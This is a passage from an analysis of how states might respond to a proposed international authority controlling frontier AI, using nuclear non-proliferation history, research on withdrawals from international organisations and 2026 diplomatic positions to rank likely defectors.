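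Researchers disagree about how common this is. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann studied more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements and found that countries that received help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced security threats. Nicholas Miller replied in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that a power programme gives a country useful skills but also makes a weapons effort easier to detect and sanctions more painful. The two findings are easier to reconcile if the kind of help matters. A power station that needs foreign fuel keeps its owner dependent on the supplier, while training and research equipment stay useful after the supplier leaves.

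If the same holds for AI, it would be safer for the authority to let members use its models than to give them copies, and to offer courses to doctors than to people who build models. Nuclear technology has a fairly clear bottleneck, because a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. Even so, Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not specify whether the right to peaceful nuclear energy includes enriching uranium, and Iran has long insisted that it does. A charter that promised members "peaceful AI development" without defining its limits would invite the same argument about training runs.

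### The World AI Cooperation Organization

In July 2025 the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. According to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*, the offer included training, research partnerships and open-source models, and Li warned delegates, many from developing countries, about an AI "monopoly". The proposal did not win formal approval that year, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*.

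It did better a year later, when 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. The signatories included Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) also lists Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, and counts 10 African and 12 Asian signatories.

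Eight more countries signed at the end of the month. *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Viet Nam, and Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) adds Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. On 9 November the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, gave the number of founding members as 38, according to *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, a report by 曹 and 孙 (2026) for the state news agency Xinhua. The original 29 and these eight add up to 38 if the 29 did not include China, which signed at the same ceremony as they did.

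Signing committed these governments to very little. A treaty normally binds a state only once the state ratifies it, and no government did so for nearly four months. China was the first, on 6 November, as Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reported. The organisation's stated aims are to promote cooperation and to keep AI beneficial, safe and fair. It controls no frontier AI and has no announced power to stop anyone from building it.

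The membership shows that about a fifth of the governments in the United Nations will join an AI organisation that offers help and asks for little. Few of them had a frontier programme that a stronger body could have asked them to give up. This fits the expectation that countries without frontier AI would be the easiest to attract, but it doesn't show that they would accept inspections or a permanent ban on training.

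It also does not show that the benefits persuaded them. American export controls limit the advanced chips that Russia and Iran can buy, and both had political reasons to support a Chinese project. Others may have wanted to please a large trading partner. A state may also get access to AI because it is already politically aligned with the supplier, as Walt thought was often the case with aid. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported, for example, that the United States relaxed its chip restrictions on the United Arab Emirates after that country supported it in the conflict with Iran. Separating these motives would require knowing what China offered each government and whether similar governments turned down the same offer.

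Members can also keep using American AI. Brazil or Indonesia could send officials to a course in Shanghai while running an American model in its ministries. Joining is therefore as consistent with hedging as with siding with China. The authority would require a much harder choice, because it would be the only lawful source of frontier AI.

China's case for the organisation could make that choice even harder. At a briefing in October 2026, Guo said that every country has a right to the basic capabilities for developing AI independently, according to Xinhua's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026). The authority would have to deny its members that right at the frontier. A government that joined the Shanghai organisation hoping to build its own advanced AI one day might accept the authority's training courses and computing time, but it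 would have reason to refuse the ban that came with them.

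## Which states would defect first

A government that wanted its own advanced AI could defect from the authority's ban by refusing to sign the treaty, signing it and secretly training forbidden models, leaving after some years of membership, or organizing a rival project with other governments. These options require different resources, and the state most likely to refuse to sign may be one of the least likely to train models in secret.

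### Four ways to defect

A state that refuses to join does so openly, and would lose the authority's benefits and, under Forethought's plan, all AI-related trade. Refusal therefore suits a state that can build frontier AI without help, or one that others would hesitate to punish.

Cheating in secret suits a government that could not bear that punishment. It keeps the benefits of membership until it is caught, but it has to hide chips, electricity use and engineers. A government that controls its press and its companies would find this easier than one whose engineers change jobs and talk to journalists. The United States could build a forbidden model more easily than any other country, but it might struggle to keep one secret.

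A member that had closed its laboratories would start far behind if it withdrew, so for most governments threatening to withdraw would be more useful than withdrawing. The exception is a member with large data centres on its own soil, which is why Forethought worries most about the United States.

Founding a rival body takes chips, engineers and states willing to follow. Today only the United States or China could easily lead such a project, though a group of mid-sized economies might manage it together.

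These choices would also come at different times. Refusals would be visible the day the treaty opened for signature, while cheating might take years to discover. A member would probably withdraw after a decision it could not accept.

### What would predict defection

Under the earlier condition for resistance, *p* > (*s* + *c*)/*V*, the likely defectors are states with a high chance of success, *p*, or states that would keep little of their autonomy, *s*, if they joined. A state that can build frontier AI alone has a higher *p*. A state with a large AI industry would lose more by joining, so *s* is a smaller share of *V*. A government whose preferences are far from those of the authority's majority should also expect a smaller *s*, because the majority could later change the terms against it.

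Nuclear weapons lower *c*, what a state loses by resisting, because they make the harshest punishments too dangerous to use. Suppose a leading AI state has a 0.6 chance of success, with *V* = 10 and *s* = 4. If nuclear weapons keep *c* at 1, the threshold is 0.5 and the state should resist. Without them, *c* might be 3 and the threshold 0.7, so it should join. For a small state with *V* = 2, *s* = 1.5 and *c* = 1, the threshold is 1.25, so resisting is not worthwhile even if success is certain.

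Defection is safer for a state if the ally that protects it is outside the authority. An ally inside the authority can discourage defection by threatening to withdraw its troops, a possibility South Korea had to consider in the 1970s.

Domestic politics affects all of these quantities because leaders also want to stay in office. A president whose supporters own AI companies may value autonomy more than one whose voters fear those companies. Domestic politics is the hardest predictor to use in advance because an election can reverse its effect.

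### India, Pakistan and Israel

The Non-Proliferation Treaty provides a partial test. It recognised only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China as nuclear powers, because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Any other state could join only without nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three built nuclear weapons.

India had the means and a motive to build nuclear weapons. It already had a research reactor and a plant for separating plutonium. China had defeated it in a border war in 1962 and tested a bomb in 1964. India asked the existing nuclear powers for guarantees of protection but got none that it trusted. Joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty would have made its inferiority to China permanent. Indian governments of different parties have objected ever since that the treaty discriminates between states.

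Pakistan repeatedly offered to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty if India did. Pakistan's leader, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, started its nuclear weapons programme in January 1972, weeks after India had defeated Pakistan in a war that turned its eastern half into Bangladesh. Pakistan had belonged to two American-backed alliances, but neither had prevented the defeat. Israel faced hostile neighbours without a formal defence treaty, and it had obtained a reactor from France. It probably had a usable weapon by 1967, before the treaty opened for signature, so joining would have meant giving that weapon up.

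In these cases, a lack of reliable protection predicts defection better than ability does. West Germany and Japan had far more industry than Pakistan, but they had American protection and joined. Sweden is an exception. It had no formal ally and had done serious research on nuclear weapons, yet it gave up the option of building them and joined. How far a state's views are from the majority's also predicts defection poorly. India was a leader of the Non-Aligned Movement and so was close to the majority on many questions, but it did not join, even though most of the movement's members did.

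Domestic politics seems to influence when a holdout joins a treaty. South Africa built six nuclear weapons, then dismantled them and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, as apartheid was ending. Argentina joined in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, after civilian governments had replaced military ones. But the threats to South Africa had also shrunk by 1991, since Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the Cold War was over, so domestic change may not have been the main cause there.

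States that refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty faced weaker penalties than its supporters had hoped. In 1969 the United States stopped pressing Israel to sign, apparently on the understanding that Israel would neither test a weapon nor announce that it had one. Washington gave Pakistan large amounts of aid in the 1980s because it needed Pakistani help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. In 2008 the main nuclear suppliers exempted India from their rule against selling to countries that refuse full inspections. A state that powerful members need for other purposes can therefore expect exceptions, and India would probably be in that position again with an AI body.

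Staying outside the authority would be harder with AI than with nuclear weapons, because a model soon falls behind, while a bomb can still deter decades after it is built. A state that stayed out would need a continuing supply of chips and engineers to keep its programme useful. Pakistan was able to build a small arsenal slowly with stolen centrifuge designs, but a slow AI programme might never catch up. Fewer poor countries would therefore probably refuse to join than the nuclear record suggests, unless they can make do with what a patron gives them.

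### North Korea

North Korea cheated on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and later withdrew from it. It joined in 1985 under pressure from the Soviet Union, which had promised it power reactors, but did not accept full inspections until 1992. Inspectors then found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. In March 1993 it announced that it would leave the treaty, and in June it suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect.

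North Korea's threat to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty worked. In 1994 the United States agreed to arrange two power reactors and supplies of fuel oil, and North Korea froze its plutonium programme. In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. It left the treaty in January 2003, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993, and it tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. The Security Council imposed no sanctions until that year.

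North Korea had meanwhile lost its allies' protection. The Soviet Union recognised South Korea in 1990 and broke up the next year, and China recognised South Korea in 1992. But North Korea had begun work on its plutonium plant in the 1980s, when both alliances still looked sound, so losing them may do more to explain why it continued the programme than why it started it.

Iraq and Libya also cheated without leaving the treaty. Inspectors learned the full extent of Iraq's programme only after the country lost the 1991 Gulf War, and Libya gave up its programme in 2003. All three were closed dictatorships with enemies they could not match with conventional forces. The pattern is plausible, but it includes only the states that were caught and would miss any that cheated more skilfully.

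North Korea obtained training and technology as a member of the nuclear treaty, and left when it no longer needed the treaty. A member of the authority could try the same with engineers and chips. But it would have to finish its own system before anyone stopped it, and the authority would have better means of stopping it than the nuclear inspectors had.

### Withdrawals from international organisations

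A few nuclear cases cannot show why states leave international bodies in general. For *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) searched news reports and archives for every exit from a formal organisation with a treaty, a secretariat, regular meetings and at least three member states. They found 488 exits since 1914, in data covering 198 countries and 534 organisations. About 80% were withdrawals, and the rest were suspensions.

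States rarely withdraw from international organisations. They did so 387 times between 1914 and 2022, which is three to four times a year and less than once per organisation in the data over the whole period. By some calculations, governments carry out only about 10% of their threats to leave. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas conclude that withdrawal is usually a last attempt to bargain for change. The United States, for example, threatened in 2018 to leave the Universal Postal Union, won lower costs for itself, and stayed.

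States are more likely to leave an international organization when their preferred policies have moved away from those of other members. Declining power also makes leaving more likely, because a declining state expects to have even less influence later, while a rising state can wait. About half of the states that leave eventually return. The United States has left UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, and come back twice, and it is due to leave again at the end of 2026.

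If states defect sooner when their power is declining, trends in ordinary power suggest that Russia would leave the authority sooner than India or China. But if the authority's AI made its members' chips and engineers less necessary, they could all lose power at once, so even a country with a growing economy might threaten to withdraw early.

Surprisingly, the study does not find that populism and nationalism are consistent causes of withdrawal, or that states are more likely to leave organisations with strong enforcement. Other researchers give nationalism a larger role. Strong powers could still lead many states to refuse to join the authority, even if few members later left. A government that dislikes strong enforcement may never join an organisation that has it, in which case it cannot appear in the data as having left.

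Most exits do not lead to others, but the exit of a powerful state makes further exits more likely. Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, and eight more countries had left by 2017, including France, Belgium and New Zealand. Some may have left because they shared Britain's complaints, not because Britain had gone. Organisations usually survive withdrawals, although they are more likely to shut down when founders leave. Under Forethought's plan, an American exit would be especially dangerous for the authority, because half the data centres would be in the United States.

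Some governments leave one international organisation and form another. Between 1949 and 1952 the Soviet Union and its allies left several global bodies, including the World Health Organization, and formed regional ones. More recently, Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger left the Economic Community of West African States, which had suspended them after military coups, and formed the Alliance of Sahel States. In both cases the countries that left had partners, which a state defecting alone from the AI authority would lack.

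None of the bodies in this record controlled a technology that could make its members powerless, so the study is a better guide to ordinary diplomatic discontent than to a government's fear of permanently losing its independence.

### How governments lined up in 2026

Governments have begun to take public positions on weaker controls. In a joint statement on 21 September 2026, the leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and call states together when AI systems passed certain levels of capability.

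The first 20 signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. None of the 20 had nuclear weapons. A day later there were 21, and The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) noted that the United States and China were missing.

France and Britain, which both have nuclear weapons, signed a different text on 9 November, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone also signed, as did nine companies. The signatories promised common evaluation methods and better incident reporting, and developers promised to build in ways of shutting down their own models. But the declaration states that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone,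 which is an argument against handing frontier AI to one body.

The American government opposed global control outright. President Trump told the General Assembly in September that his government would not accept any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The next day Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). But Washington accepted a narrow deal with China on AI incidents, so it objects less to cooperation than to a body that others could control.

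China took a softer line. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) said Beijing was not opposed to international oversight within the UN. According to Xinhua, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that he wanted an early global framework with broad consensus. Fu also defended each country's right to choose its own AI technology and criticised exclusive "small circles" that force states to take sides. China has a veto in the Security Council, and a consensus rule would give it one in other bodies. Its position is therefore compatible with joining a body it could block, but counts strongly against joining a club like Forethought's, which would admit China only after others had written the rules.

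Russia was less willing to accept any strong authority. According to Xinhua's report of the meeting, its representative told the Council that states should decide on controls at the national level and that talks should be between governments and by consensus. Russia's UN mission also warned that Western countries might use their numbers in the Council to impose an approach that protected their lead in AI, according to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI. The Soviet Union made the same complaint about the majority behind the Baruch Plan.

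In September, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a shared framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. On 23 November he asked countries to develop it within a year, Al Jazeera reported. He cannot compel any government to do so.

States gave up very little by signing either declaration. None agreed to stop training anything, and few had a frontier programme to stop. President Macron of France told the General Assembly that every region should develop its own computing power and language models, and that France meant to take part in the frontier race. A government with that view could sign a text about testing, but it could not easily accept a ban. Kazakhstan signed the September call and also joined China's World AI Cooperation Organization, so its signatures are weak evidence of which side it would choose.

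A government that rejects a body that can only set standards will almost certainly reject one that would close its laboratories, unless it expects to control the second body. Acceptance is weaker evidence, because a government may accept the standards body and still refuse the stronger one. We can therefore learn more from the events of 2026 about the United States, which refused, than about the countries that accepted.

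Even the American refusal may not last, because a later president might find support for joining among the public and AI companies. The Irish Times' *The vast majority of Americans are hostile to AI* (2026) contrasts public opinion with Trump's view that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. The companies also differ from their government. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in Paris, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Security Council that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

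### A likely order

The table ranks states under each of the three views, from most likely to defect early (1) to least likely (7), and lists the form that defection or evasion would probably take. The rankings are for an authority that invites every state, is controlled by no government, and would close all frontier programmes outside its own laboratories.

| State or group | States resist threats | States join for gain | States avoid choosing |
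|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1: refuses | 1: refuses, unless it gets a controlling share | 1: refuses |
| China | 2: founds a rival | 2: demands that the United States give up its lead first | 2: founds a rival if talks fail |
| Russia | 3: refuses | 6: joins for access, leaves if the authority weakens | 4: obstructs, and leaves open resistance to China |
| India | 4: refuses | 4: holds out for better terms | 3: delays, and keeps its own programme |
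| Other nuclear-armed states | 5: some refuse, some cheat | 5: join if the price is right | 6: wait for larger powers |
| Wealthy states with AI ambitions | 6: follow their protectors | 3: hold out for better terms | 5: join, and keep chips in reserve |
| Small states | 7: give in | 7: join early | 7: sign late or not at all |

If Walt is right that states form alliances in response to threats, nuclear powers should be among the first to defect. They can refuse with less fear of attack, and an authority able to find their hidden weapons would threaten them more than other states. Russia would probably defect before India because it disagrees more with the likely majority and already suspects Western motives. Japan, South Korea and Germany have more AI industry than some nuclear powers, but they depend on American protection and would find it hard to resist a body that the United States had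 joined. If the United States stayed out, they might stay out too.

If Schweller is right that many states join for profit, what a state would give up matters more than what it fears. Wealthy states with AI ambitions move up to third place, because they have paid for chips and data centres they hoped to use at the frontier. Russia falls to sixth. It has little frontier AI to lose, and American export controls limit its access to advanced chips, so membership could give it something it cannot now buy, though it would stay loyal only about as long as the benefits lasted. China would still be a difficult case, because the authority would take away its hope of overtaking the United States but also end the American lead.

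If most states avoid choosing, open defection would be uncommon, and the order of defection would depend on which states can rely on others to resist the authority. The United States and China could not, so they would probably defect first. Russia could rely largely on China. India would be less comfortable doing that, since if China defeated the authority, India would face Chinese AI across a disputed border. India would probably negotiate for years and keep its engineers employed in the meantime.

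The other nuclear-armed states differ too much for a single forecast. Britain and France could join if they had a real say in decisions. Pakistan would probably base its decision on India's, as it did before. Israel might want a quiet exception like the one it obtained in 1969. North Korea would be the most likely to cheat under any of the three views, although its shortage of chips would limit what it could build.

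Small states come last in every column, partly because they have few means to defect. Many also expect to gain. Developing countries hope AI will let them skip stages of technological development, according to The Irish Times' *AI might kill us all but we want it* (2026). They could turn against the authority if its ban seemed to keep them permanently dependent. Small states with no AI ambitions of their own could also undermine the ban by letting a richer country hide a data centre on their territory.

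All three rankings put the United States first and China second. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because each relies on the same fact, that these two countries could build frontier AI alone and would lose the most by stopping. The ranking also depends on the body's terms. Under Forethought's plan, the United States would hold a majority of votes and China would begin outside, so China would probably rank first. The United States would then be more likely to join and later seize the project than to refuse at the start.

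### What would overturn the order

The top of this ranking would be wrong if an American government let foreign inspectors halt a training run at an American company while China still refused to admit them. A promise to consider inspections would not be enough, since it is easy to make and a later president could drop it. The strongest evidence against China's place in the ranking would be if it stayed in a body after being outvoted on a decision that hurt its interests. That cannot happen under consensus rules, which is one reason to give little weight to China's support for the UN until it accepts a vote it might lose.

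India would be the best test of the nuclear comparison. If it joined on the same terms as Brazil or Indonesia, without special recognition as a leading power, then its long refusal to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty had more to do with China's nuclear weapons than with a general objection to unequal rules.

Russia would be the best test of the three views, because its place in the order of defection differs so much between them. Suppose the authority offered Russia chips and good access to its AI, and credibly limited how it could use its own weapons. If Russia accepted, that would support Schweller. If it refused and looked for allies, Walt's account would look better. If it took the chips, praised the treaty and kept delaying ratification, that would fit the third view.

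If many small states refused to join after both the United States and China had joined, that would be evidence against all three orders. These states would be giving up benefits to oppose a body they could not stop, so neither their ability to resist nor their material losses would explain the refusal. The most likely reasons would be resentment of unequal rules or fear that the authority would never let them leave.
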